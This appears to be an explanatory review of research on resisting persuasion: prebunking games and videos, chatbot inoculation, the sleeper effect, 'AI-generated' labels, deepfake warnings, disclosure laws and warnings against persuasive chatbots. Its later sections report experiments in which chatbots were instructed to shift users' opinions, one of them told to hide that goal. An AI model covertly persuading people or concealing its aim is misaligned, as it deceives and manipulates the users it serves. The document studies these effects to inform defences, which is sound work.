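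An advantage of the videos is that a lesson about scapegoating might help someone who reads a false story about an election, while a refutation about vaccines would not. But the viewer has to remember the lesson, notice the technique and then discount the story. Each of those steps can fail, and most of the research measures only whether people notice the technique. The quizzes also tell people to look for manipulation, and people get no such prompt when the influence is hidden.

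### A 19-second video on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this approach. ("Prebunking" is a common name for inoculation against misinformation.) The researchers made a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. In February 2025 they showed it to 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. They tested its effect with a short quiz, which can measure only a little.

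One to ten days later, some users saw a different made-up headline and a question about which technique it used, fearmongering (the correct answer) or false dilemma. Of the 403 people who answered after watching the video, 60% were right, compared with 38% of the 403 who answered without seeing it. The difference was 21 percentage points (confidence interval about 15 to 28).

Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the comparison group did worse than chance. Many users may not have known what the two terms meant. The video could have raised the score by teaching them what to call a frightening headline, without making them less likely to believe one. Van der Linden and colleagues describe recognising a technique as only a first step towards resistance, and they didn't ask whether people found the headline credible.

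The quiz also had no neutral headline. Someone who concluded from the video that every dramatic headline is fearmongering would have answered correctly, so the quiz can't show whether viewers became more discerning.

The two groups may have differed from the start. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow random assignment, so the researchers divided users by birth month, which should be nearly as good. But in the group shown the video, they gave the quiz only to people who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of those it reached. These people were probably more interested in manipulation than those who skipped the video, and the comparison group wasn't filtered this way. Fewer than 1% of users in either group answered, which could have added further differences.

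Even if the video caused the whole 21-point difference among people who watched it, the average improvement across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points, assuming it did nothing for the 88% who didn't watch it. That might still be worth paying for at $8.25 per thousand showings.

### Do the games teach people to distrust everything?

Neither of these quizzes included honest content, but several studies of the games had players rate both true and false headlines before and after playing. Players usually trusted the false headlines less afterwards. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham argued in 2023 that this does not necessarily mean players had become better at telling true headlines from false ones.

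Suppose that before playing a game, people call 70% of false headlines and 30% of true headlines fake, and that afterwards the figures are 80% and 42%. The players have only become readier to call any headline fake, but a researcher who looked only at the false headlines would see a 10-point improvement. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to tell true from false from the general readiness to answer "fake". The first is called discrimination, which here means the same as discernment, and the second is called response bias. In this example, response bias has changed and discrimination has stayed almost the same.

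Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to data from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. In effect, they measured how often a player rates a randomly chosen true headline better than a randomly chosen false one. A player who guessed would do so half the time, and lowering every rating by one point would not change the score. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve this score. They made players more likely to call news false, whether or not it was.

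If this is right, the games could do harm. Most news people see from established outlets is accurate, so a general increase in distrust would lead them to reject more true claims than false ones.

The games' developers and their colleagues have replied in several ways. In 2024, Johannes Leder and colleagues added exercises in which players judged headlines and learned whether they were right, and this improved discernment. The change is sensible, but it suggests that the original game was incomplete.

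Another reply is that inoculation aims to help people spot manipulation, and an accurate story can be manipulative too. van der Linden and colleagues give the example of climate change, a real threat that some communicators describe in unrealistically hopeless terms. Someone who gives such a story a lower rating is not mistaken by this standard, even though the story's main claim is true. This may be of little reassurance to readers who mainly want to know what to believe.

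In 2024, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues ran five studies with 7,286 people to test separately whether they could recognise emotional manipulation and whether they could tell true headlines from false ones. Some of the true headlines and some of the false ones were emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They got better at that only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy, mainly because they believed more of the true headlines.

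The newest pooled analyses favour inoculation. In 2025 Almog Simchon and colleagues applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. Inoculated people became better at telling reliable from unreliable content, without becoming more distrustful overall. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis that also found people became better at telling the two apart.

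These results don't necessarily contradict the critics. The reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham covers two games, while the larger one also includes videos and written messages, which may work better. Much of the research also uses headlines that the researchers wrote to illustrate a technique. With such headlines, spotting the technique is nearly the same task as spotting the unreliable headline. Pennycook and colleagues deliberately separated the two tasks. The charge that inoculation in general makes people distrust everything now looks wrong, but there is much less evidence that it helps people judge the truth of ordinary news, where honest writers also use emotional language. Van der Linden is an author of both pooled analyses and helped to develop several of the treatments, so an analysis by an independent team would be valuable.

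### How quickly does the protection fade?

In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, people inoculated by playing the game *Bad News* still rated false headlines as less reliable three months later if the researchers had tested them at regular intervals, apparently because the tests worked as practice. Without those tests, much of the effect had gone within two months.

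In 2025 the same group reported five further experiments with a total of 11,759 people. Written messages and videos could remain effective for a month, while the effect of the game faded faster. Protection declined mainly because people forgot the lesson. Boosters, or short follow-up treatments, restored some of the protection when they refreshed people's memory of it. For these treatments, remembering the lesson seems to matter more than staying motivated to defend one's belief, which is what McGuire had expected protection to depend on.

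This makes the five-month result from Instagram surprising. When van der Linden and colleagues repeated the quiz in July 2025, 66% of the video group and 44% of the comparison group answered correctly. The effect of a single 19-second exposure, now 22 points, hadn't faded. The researchers suggest that one simple technique is easier to remember than several, and Maertens and colleagues found that short treatments about a single tactic last longer than broader ones.

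But the follow-up provides weaker evidence than the first quiz. Only 244 people from the video group answered, against 432 from the comparison group, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them had also taken part in February. Those who responded may have been the most interested viewers, who would have done well anyway. If the difference between the groups came from who answered rather than from the video, there would also be no reason to expect it to fade.

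A booster requires someone to reach the same people again. Advertisers and schools can do that, and so can software that people use every day, which could show a reminder just before they need it.

### Inoculation by chatbot

A written refutation is the same for every reader, including those who already know the answer and those who have a different objection. A chatbot can ask what a person thinks, respond to that and have the person practise a reply. McGuire's theory gives some reason to expect this to help, since he attributed the weakness of truisms partly to people's lack of practice in defending them.

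Szabó, Yang and colleagues built a system called MindFort to test the idea (*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, 2026). Its chatbot, Forty, first takes the opposing side on a topic such as binge drinking, then leads the user to disprove common misconceptions about it. Each participant completed four lessons on different topics. They used the chatbot in one, read a supportive essay in another, wrote their own refutations in a third and had no treatment in the remaining one. Each lesson ended with a persuasive article that attacked the true claim about the topic, using the misconceptions that the treatments had covered.

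Among the 61 people in the analysis, certainty in the true claim fell after the article by an average of 0.5 points on a 15-point scale for those who had the chatbot lesson. It fell by 1.6 points for those who did the writing, 1.8 for those who did the reading and 2.2 for those who had no treatment. The chatbot looks far better than the rest, and a direct comparison with no treatment was significant (P = 0.001). Szabó and colleagues conclude that the method works.

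Their other analyses give much less support. One test found no significant difference among the four lessons (P = 0.09). In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot reduced the loss by only 0.32 points compared with no treatment, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.1. The supportive essay reduced it slightly more, by 0.45 points, but neither result was significant.

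The averages are also hard to reconcile. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and fell by 0.5 after the article, which should leave people about a quarter of a point below where they started. But the reported loss over the whole lesson is 1.35 points, compared with 0.54 for the supportive essay. This is probably because the researchers removed outliers before the analysis, so the averages describe somewhat different sets of people. If so, a few extreme answers change the result a lot. The experiment shows that people will take part in such conversations, but it can't show that a conversation protects them better than an essay. People also read the article immediately after the treatment, which left no time for the delayed effect McGuire expected.

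Linegar and colleagues ran a much larger experiment just before the 2024 US presidential election, with 5,432 registered voters in the first wave. The treatment answered rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten voters discussed their topic with a chatbot, and the rest read an article with much the same information. A control group in each format received material on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours.

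The chatbot had less freedom than Forty because it followed a script that introduced each rumour, presented the facts against it and asked for the voter's reaction. One AI component interpreted the voter's message, another kept track of the script and a third wrote the reply. Like Forty, it ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models might be better at following what a person objects to.

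After voters read the articles, agreement with the rumours had risen by 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the comparison group and fallen by 0.13 points among inoculated voters. This 0.32-point difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. About a week later, after the election, the difference was 0.20 points, with an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.35.

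Many of these voters already believed the rumours to some extent. Average belief at the start was 4.7 out of 10, and about 7 among Republicans. For those voters, the treatment was closer to correcting a belief than to preventing one, which may help explain why the effect was small compared with those in studies of truisms.

Voters' confidence in the national vote count also rose by 0.16 points on the same kind of scale. After the election, that difference was no longer distinguishable from zero, because Republicans, whose candidate had won, became far more confident whether or not they had received the inoculation.

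The chatbot did not clearly outperform the article at reducing belief in the rumours. The article condition had only 624 people, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either. Since an article is cheaper and easier to check for errors, the chatbot would need a clearer benefit to justify the extra effort.

The treatment also reduced belief in rumours it had not mentioned. Voters who learned about the voter rolls became more sceptical of claims about non-citizen voting, and vice versa, by an average of 0.48 points at first and 0.44 a week later. Linegar and colleagues see this as the broad protection that McGuire predicted. Surprisingly, the effect was larger than on the rumours the treatment answered, possibly because voters had just read articles promoting those rumours but not the others. Those articles may have weakened some of the protection.

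General reassurance about elections could produce the same pattern. A voter who concludes that American elections are well run will doubt any rumour of fraud, including true ones. The main outcomes were belief in false rumours and trust in elections, which can't distinguish that voter from one who has learned to judge such claims on the evidence. Testing whether inoculated voters still believed a well-documented report of a real election error would have distinguished the two.

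## Does it help to know who or what is speaking?

A refutation is useful only if someone can predict which arguments are coming. Naming the source takes less foresight, since the same disclosure can go on every message. Lawmakers have mostly chosen this approach for AI. If it reduces persuasion, it should do so through discounting, which means giving a message less weight because of doubts about its source.

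A reader who sees that a chatbot wrote an article will discount it only if she trusts chatbots less than the author she would otherwise have assumed. She also needs to have the chatbot in mind when she forms her opinion, which may be weeks after she read the article.

### When do people rely on the source?

Judging a claim by who makes it is quicker than checking the claim. According to psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident in a judgement. Someone who knows nothing about a topic may rely on a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right", while someone who already has a settled opinion can use that instead.

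Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, found this pattern when they pooled 53 comparisons with about 4,500 people. Each compared people who received a message from a credible source with people who received the same message from a source with little credibility. The credible source persuaded people more, by an average d of 0.35 right after the message and 0.21 when measured again, typically about two weeks later. The table shows how much this advantage depended on what people already thought and knew.

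| | Right after the message | At the later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion yet, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion yet, much knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, much knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The source mattered most to people who had neither an opinion nor much knowledge, and its influence also fell the most among them. Messages that came with no information about the source lost only 0.07 of their effect over the same period, so the source's influence seems to have faded faster than that of the arguments. However, nobody had asked participants whether they already held an opinion, so Kumkale and colleagues inferred it from the topic. They counted gun control as familiar and a fictitious product as new, but such topics differ in other ways too.

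In a meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source. They presume that people consider a source credible unless they learn otherwise. If so, readers would also assume that unlabelled AI text comes from a credible source, and a label could correct that assumption.

The source also has to be prominent. In experiments that Chaiken and Alice Eagly published in 1983, students received the same message from a likable or an unlikable speaker on video, on audio tape or in writing. The speaker's likability made a large difference on video and audio but little in writing. The unlikable speaker was more persuasive in writing than on video or audio, because readers had no face or voice to remind them of him. Most AI-generated persuasion is also written.

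Repeating a source's name can make up for not showing the source's face. In a 1972 experiment by Weber, which Kumkale and colleagues include, the text of a message named its source either twice or 22 times. Three weeks later, the credible source's advantage was −0.06 among people who had seen the name twice and 0.42 among those who had seen it 22 times. After seven weeks, in other groups, the figures were 0.14 and 1.11. Each figure comes from 40 people or fewer, so the exact sizes mean little, but the advantage was larger with more repetition at both delays.

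### How a discredited message can gain influence

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. Persuasion normally fades, but the film's effect, measured against soldiers who hadn't seen it, was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group called this the sleeper effect and suspected that the soldiers discounted the film at first because of who made it, but later forgot to do so.

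Suppose a woman reads a well-argued article against a new bridge and then learns that a ferry company paid for it. That evening she remembers both the arguments and the ferry company, so her opinion hardly changes. When a neighbour mentions the bridge a month later, she remembers the arguments about traffic and cost but not the ferry company, and she finds that she is against the bridge.

She may still remember who paid for the article. When Hovland and Walter Weiss tested people's memory in 1951, many could still name the untrustworthy source. They suggested that the link between the source and the topic had weakened, so that thinking of the topic no longer brought the source to mind. An experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland in 1953 supports this. By Kumkale and colleagues' calculation, a credible speaker began with an advantage of 0.35 over one with little credibility. Three weeks later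 the advantage had shrunk to 0.02, but it was 0.75 among people whom the researchers first reminded of the speaker.

It also matters when people learn about the source. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) treats the message and the discrediting information as opposing communications that fade at different speeds, with whichever comes first lasting longer. Across the paper's experiments, the sleeper effect appeared mostly when people learned about the source after reading the message. In the last experiment, agreement with the message later rose by 0.23 and 0.30 in the two groups that read the discrediting note afterwards, but fell by 0.08 among people who had read the note first.

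*The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests that people who know from the start that a source is unreliable build that doubt into their understanding of what they read, while people who find out later store the doubt separately and can forget it while still remembering what they read.

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets, with an average of about two and a half weeks between the message and the later measurement. Agreement rose by a d of 0.08 among people who had received a discredited message, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so the message may not have caused the increase. Agreement fell by a d of 0.21 among people who had heard the message from a credible source.

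On average, then, a discredited message's influence stays the same over time, while the same message from a trusted source loses some of its initial advantage. Researchers call this a relative sleeper effect. The woman in the example shows an absolute sleeper effect, in which a person becomes more persuaded over time while people who never saw the message do not.

Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement rose more over time when the arguments were strong, when the discrediting information had suppressed their effect at first, when that information came after the message, and when people had the ability or motivation to think about what they read. An experiment that Charles Gruder and colleagues published in 1978 illustrates the role of initial suppression. One group read a message and then a note that its conclusion was false. The note was weak, since these readers were still 0.40 closer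 to the message's position than people who hadn't read it, and their agreement later rose by only 0.05. Two other groups read a stronger note, which also provoked them to resist. It removed almost all of the message's initial effect (0.07 and −0.02 remained), and their agreement later rose by 0.44 and 0.39.

Part of that contrast may be an artefact, because a small group that happens to score low at first tends to score higher the next time. The groups that received the discredited message in these studies were small, averaging 27 people. Pratkanis and colleagues called the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate", and a 1973 review had advised researchers to give up on it.

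The less dramatic version, in which a source's effect on credibility fades over time, is better established and may matter more for labels. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims labelled as advertising as less credible than claims from a trustworthy tester, but the difference was much smaller at a later test. Online, the label may also go missing. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* gives the example of someone who sees a news story with a warning and later receives it from a friend without one.

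### Does an "AI wrote this" label reduce persuasion?

Early results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as written by a human, especially a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI system had written them. But in a third, people who learned that advice came from AI rated its source as less competent, yet this didn't change whether they meant to use the advice. Also, asking people whether a message is persuasive doesn't measure whether it persuades them.

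In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They measured each person's opinion before and after showing them a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or funding research on artificially cooling the climate. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some people were told the author was an expert AI model, others were told it was a policy expert, and the rest were not told who the author was.

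Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over all three groups. Every group received a message, so some of this rise may be drift that the messages didn't cause. The rise was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Given the low end of that interval, the AI label may have reduced persuasion slightly, but probably by less than a fifth. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80 for the difference.

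Inattention can't explain this, because 94.6% of people in the AI-label group believed that an AI had written the message. The topics should also have strengthened the label's effect, because Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, and source credibility has its largest effect when views aren't firm.

A simpler explanation is that the label, which described the system as an expert, gave people no reason to think less of the author. Even a plain "AI-generated" label leaves readers to decide whether AI is a poor source, and by 2024 many of them were using it for advice. The messages also relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which may seem convincing no matter who wrote the messages.

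Two results hinted at a penalty for the AI label compared with the human label. Older participants moved 3.13 points less when they thought the author was an AI model than when they thought it was a human expert (P = 0.044). Excluding people who didn't believe their label widened the overall gap to 1.82 points, which was close to significant (P = 0.063), but excluding people based on their response to a treatment loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The comparison with no label is more relevant for policy because most proposals would not require human authors to label their work. Its result also agrees with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's equivalence test on labelled and unlabelled chatbots.

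The results reflect how Americans viewed AI in mid-2024. AI systems are now far more capable and many more people use them, so the same label might make a message either more or less persuasive today.

### Does it help to discredit AI in advance?

A label that gives people reasons to discount a message might work better than a neutral one. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,223 American adults in total, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025).

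For the first experiment, ChatGPT wrote a one-sided article of about 530 words in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. The researchers chose a topic that most people had heard of but few knew well. They divided 603 people into six groups of about 100. One group read an unrelated article about a retiring radio host. Another read the economics article attributed to a human author, Alex Kennedy, and the other four read it attributed to ChatGPT.

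One of those four groups received nothing else. Before the article, the second group read a passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and can produce false claims, while the third read a passage praising AI. After the article, the fourth group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated seven statements about economic policy and eight about their trust in AI-generated information.

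The critical passage lowered trust in AI (d ≈ 0.43), but it lowered agreement with the article's position by much less (d ≈ 0.07), a change that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.60). (These two effect sizes, and the figures in the table below, follow from the test statistics that Spearing and colleagues report, assuming equal group sizes.) Neither the disclaimer nor the passage praising AI significantly changed trust or agreement. The article was persuasive under both names, with no significant difference between them.

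Spearing and colleagues suspected that people had become sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. So in their second experiment, with 620 people, they added a debunking, a debriefing that also gives reasons. They told participants that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and listed the main criticisms of trickle-down economics, including that it favours the wealthy and creates few jobs.

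They also wrote a new article around seven false statements from ChatGPT. One described a professor's conference presentation of a finding that tax incentives had raised innovation by 30%, but the professor, the finding and the conference were all made up. The passage against AI was longer this time and warned people specifically that AI tools can make up statistics, studies and experts. The table shows how much closer each group was to the article's position than people who had read only a short, neutral introduction to economics.

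| What people read | Effect of the article (d) |
|---|---|
| Article only | 0.85 |
| Passage against AI, then article | 0.60 |
| Article, then debunking | 0.48 |
| Passage against AI, article, then debunking | 0.20 |

The passage again lowered trust in AI. It also appears to have reduced the article's influence by 0.25, but this was not significant (P = 0.07). The debunking reduced the article's influence by about 0.36, which was significant (P = 0.008). The two reductions did not differ significantly (P = 0.41), so the experiment doesn't show that answering the content works better than discrediting the source.

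Averaged over both experiments, the passage reduced the article's influence by about 0.16 (interval roughly −0.03 to 0.36), so the true effect could be zero or as large as the debunking's. The experiments do show that a clear drop in trust can come with a much smaller drop in influence, or none.

Using both treatments worked better than using either alone. The article's remaining influence, 0.20, was not significantly different from zero, but with about 100 people per group it could be as large as 0.47. Spearing and colleagues' claim that the combination eliminated the influence is therefore too strong. The debunking also had an advantage in timing, since people read it a minute or so before answering the questions. Its effect might fade, as with other late corrections.

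Discrediting a source after the message has worked in other research. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) used invented news events and found that people relied less on a false claim after learning that its source had a conflict of interest or a poor record. These were faults of the particular source, whereas a reader who knows that AI systems sometimes invent statistics still has to decide whether a given article contains any.

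Neither of Spearing and colleagues' experiments tested whether the passage against AI helps people tell good information from bad, because everyone who read it went on to read a misleading article. If the passage also leads people to reject good information from AI, it is hard to justify, since it does little to protect them from bad information.

### Videos that people know are fake

Knowing who or what made a message should matter more when the message is testimony than when it is an argument. Learning that GPT-4o wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse, so ignoring the label can be sensible. But a video of an official confessing to a bribe is no evidence that he took one if AI generated the video.

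In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used a deepfake, a realistic video of something that never happened. In it, a fictional official named John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. The researchers made it by replacing the actor's face with another man's. They also had a version with the actor's own face, and a control version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Viewers rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say.

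In the second of their three experiments, 275 people saw one of these videos. Some first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist.

| | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group, which couldn't hear the confession, gave an average rating of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect, far more than the AI label did in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. Still, nearly half of the people who received the warning (16 of 34) judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

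Some of them may not have believed the warning. But in the first experiment, 52 people said after a specific warning that they thought the video was fake, and 28 of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. A third experiment used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eat a burger. Half of the 30 people who accepted that this video was fake still relied on it.

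This may be less irrational than it looks. Carter exists only in the experiment, and the video is nearly all that participants learn about him. When asked whether he is guilty, they may treat the confession as part of the story and the warning as a detail within it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule out this kind of explanation. A deepfake of a politician viewers already know would be a better test. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of that kind. The study found that fake videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and that fact-checks did not undo all the damage.

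Attacking the credibility of the person in a deepfake doesn't seem to make a warning more effective. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, viewers saw a deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and further reasons to doubt the witness did not strengthen the warning. Debriefing people afterward may work better. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), political deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals, though not consistently more often than plain text did. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after participants learned the truth.

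The table shows that the generic warning made people less willing to believe the real confession, even though it didn't make them more likely to say that either video was a deepfake. Falsely claiming that the real video was a deepfake also reduced belief in it, so a guilty official could benefit from dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings altogether because such warnings can make people doubt real videos.

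### What do disclosure laws assume about users?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is already obvious. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. They must also disclose when AI has written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People must receive this information no later than their first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content.

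Two American states have laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The operator must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours, and suggest that they take a break. Two federal bills from 2023 would have required labels on AI-generated content, but Congress passed neither.

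Clark and Lewandowsky argue that such rules assume, often without lawmakers stating it, that people who know where content came from can disregard it when that is in their interest. Their experiments suggest that people can do this only in part, even when a notice explicitly labels a video as fake. A notice that a chatbot is AI is much weaker. It corrects only the mistaken belief that a human is replying, so people who never believed that learn nothing from it.

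The timing rules fit the older research fairly well. Telling people about the source before they see the message should make a sleeper effect less likely than telling them afterwards, and Kelman and Hovland's experiment suggests that reminders can restore a source's influence on judgement. But a conversation that shifts someone's political opinion can be over in minutes, so with three hours between notices, the user would see only the first. She also won't see a notice if she thinks about the issue again a week later, away from the chatbot.

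It would be unfair to judge these laws only by whether they reduce persuasion, because the state laws respond largely to worries about emotional dependence and self-harm. Both state laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels can help people choose what to read even if they don't make the text less convincing. People may also have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine. But none of the three laws requires an operator to tell users that a chatbot has instructions to argue for one side.

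## Do warnings work against a chatbot that argues for a position?

A chatbot instructed to argue for one side can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions by text with either a chatbot or a human. The chatbots moved opinions about 13 points more on a 100-point scale than a conversation about a non-political topic did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and done hours of paid research. In an August 2025 experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots raised the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. When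 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. But a campaign that reaches voters shortly before an election may not need the effect to last.

### A short warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand tested a one-paragraph written warning, which is about the simplest defence there is. Participants read that large language models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, present information selectively, and "be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." The warning didn't mention that the chatbot they were about to use had such a prompt.

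In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others. The outcome was the average of five answers, including four opinions, such as support for denser housing in the person's own neighbourhood, and a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. After the conversation, warned people were 1.81 points further from the chatbot's position than unwarned people (confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

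In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked with xAI's Grok 4.5 about one of 15 subjects, such as gun purchases or the death penalty. The same warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points. Pooling both experiments (3,208 people), Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%) and found that they did not significantly lower people's general trust in generative AI.

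Naming the chatbot's side brought no detectable gain, but the comparison was too imprecise to show whether it helped or hurt. The reported test implies an interval from roughly 3 points less protection to 3 points more, so naming the side could have doubled the warning's benefit or cancelled most of it.

Warning people which side a chatbot will take may add little if the chatbot argues openly, because its first reply reveals its position to everyone, warned or not. People can also take their time before answering, so they may not need the ten minutes between warning and message that this kind of warning required to work in Hass and Grady's experiment.

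### How 2 points out of 8 became 48%

Orchinik and Rand also pooled their results in points instead of percentages. By that calculation, unwarned people moved by 8.42 points, and the warnings reduced that movement by 2.06 points, or 24%, which is half the headline figure.

The two figures differ because the averaging and dividing were done in a different order. Orchinik and Rand split their data into 32 comparisons, one for each kind of warning on each topic or with each style of argument. They calculated a percentage reduction for each comparison and then averaged the percentages. Averaging the points first and then dividing can give a different result, as an example with invented numbers shows.

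| | Change without warning | Points removed by warning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large study | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Small study | 12 | 6 | 50% |

When researchers pool the points the warning removed, they give the large study more weight because its estimate is more precise. If it gets nine-tenths of the weight, the pooled reduction is 2.4 points. The change without a warning differs so much between the two studies that a standard pooling method weights them almost equally, giving an average of 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives a reduction of 30%, although the warning removed half of the change in both studies.

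Something similar probably happened with the 24%, whose numerator comes mainly from one experiment and whose denominator comes from both. The numerator, a pooled reduction of 2.06 points, is close to the 1.81 from the larger housing experiment. The denominator is the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved. Its interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34, so they must have moved by very different amounts in different comparisons.

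But the 48% may be too high. In the second experiment, each topic had only about 27 people per group, so chance strongly affected each percentage. Suppose the true change is 10 points without a warning and 6 with one, a reduction of 40%. Chance could turn these figures into 15 and 5 on one topic, a reduction of 67%, and into 5 and 8 on another, an increase of 60%. If each change has a standard error of 5 points, the usual formula gives standard errors of about 35 percentage points for the reduction and 190 for the increase. A pooled average that weights estimates by their precision would then count the reduction almost thirty times as heavily as the increase, making the warning look more effective than it is.

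Orchinik and Rand found no significant differences among the 32 percentages (P = 0.97), but the standard errors on the outlying results were so large that the test was unlikely to detect any. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that the warning works equally well on every topic.

Drift, by contrast, lowers the percentage. Part of the 8.42 points is probably extreme answers becoming milder, which no warning could have prevented. If drift accounted for 3 of those points, persuasion would account for the other 5.42, and removing 2.06 points would be a 38% reduction instead of 24%. Measuring the drift would take a group like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used, which answered the same questions before and after an unrelated conversation.

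The reduction in points is more certain than the reduction as a share of the chatbot's influence, because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups. These data seem compatible with a share anywhere from a quarter to a half.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a design in which drift matters less. They randomly assigned each of their 1,500 British participants one of 60 policies, and the chatbot argued for it whatever the participant thought. Ordinary drift should then move answers towards the chatbot's position about as often as away from it. But they chose policies on which chatbots had been unusually persuasive in earlier research, so the amount of persuasion isn't typical.

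The AI label alone made no meaningful difference. Another group saw the same label plus a card that read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card gave the position the chatbot would defend and quoted the relevant instructions word for word, including the one to hide its goal. People had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner above and below the chat repeated the main point throughout.

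Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the difference between the disclosure and the label at 6.83 points (interval 4.40 to 9.26). About a fifth of the people who saw the disclosure couldn't recall it correctly. If the disclosure worked only on those who recalled it correctly, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

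The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of people said afterwards that they had been talking with an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

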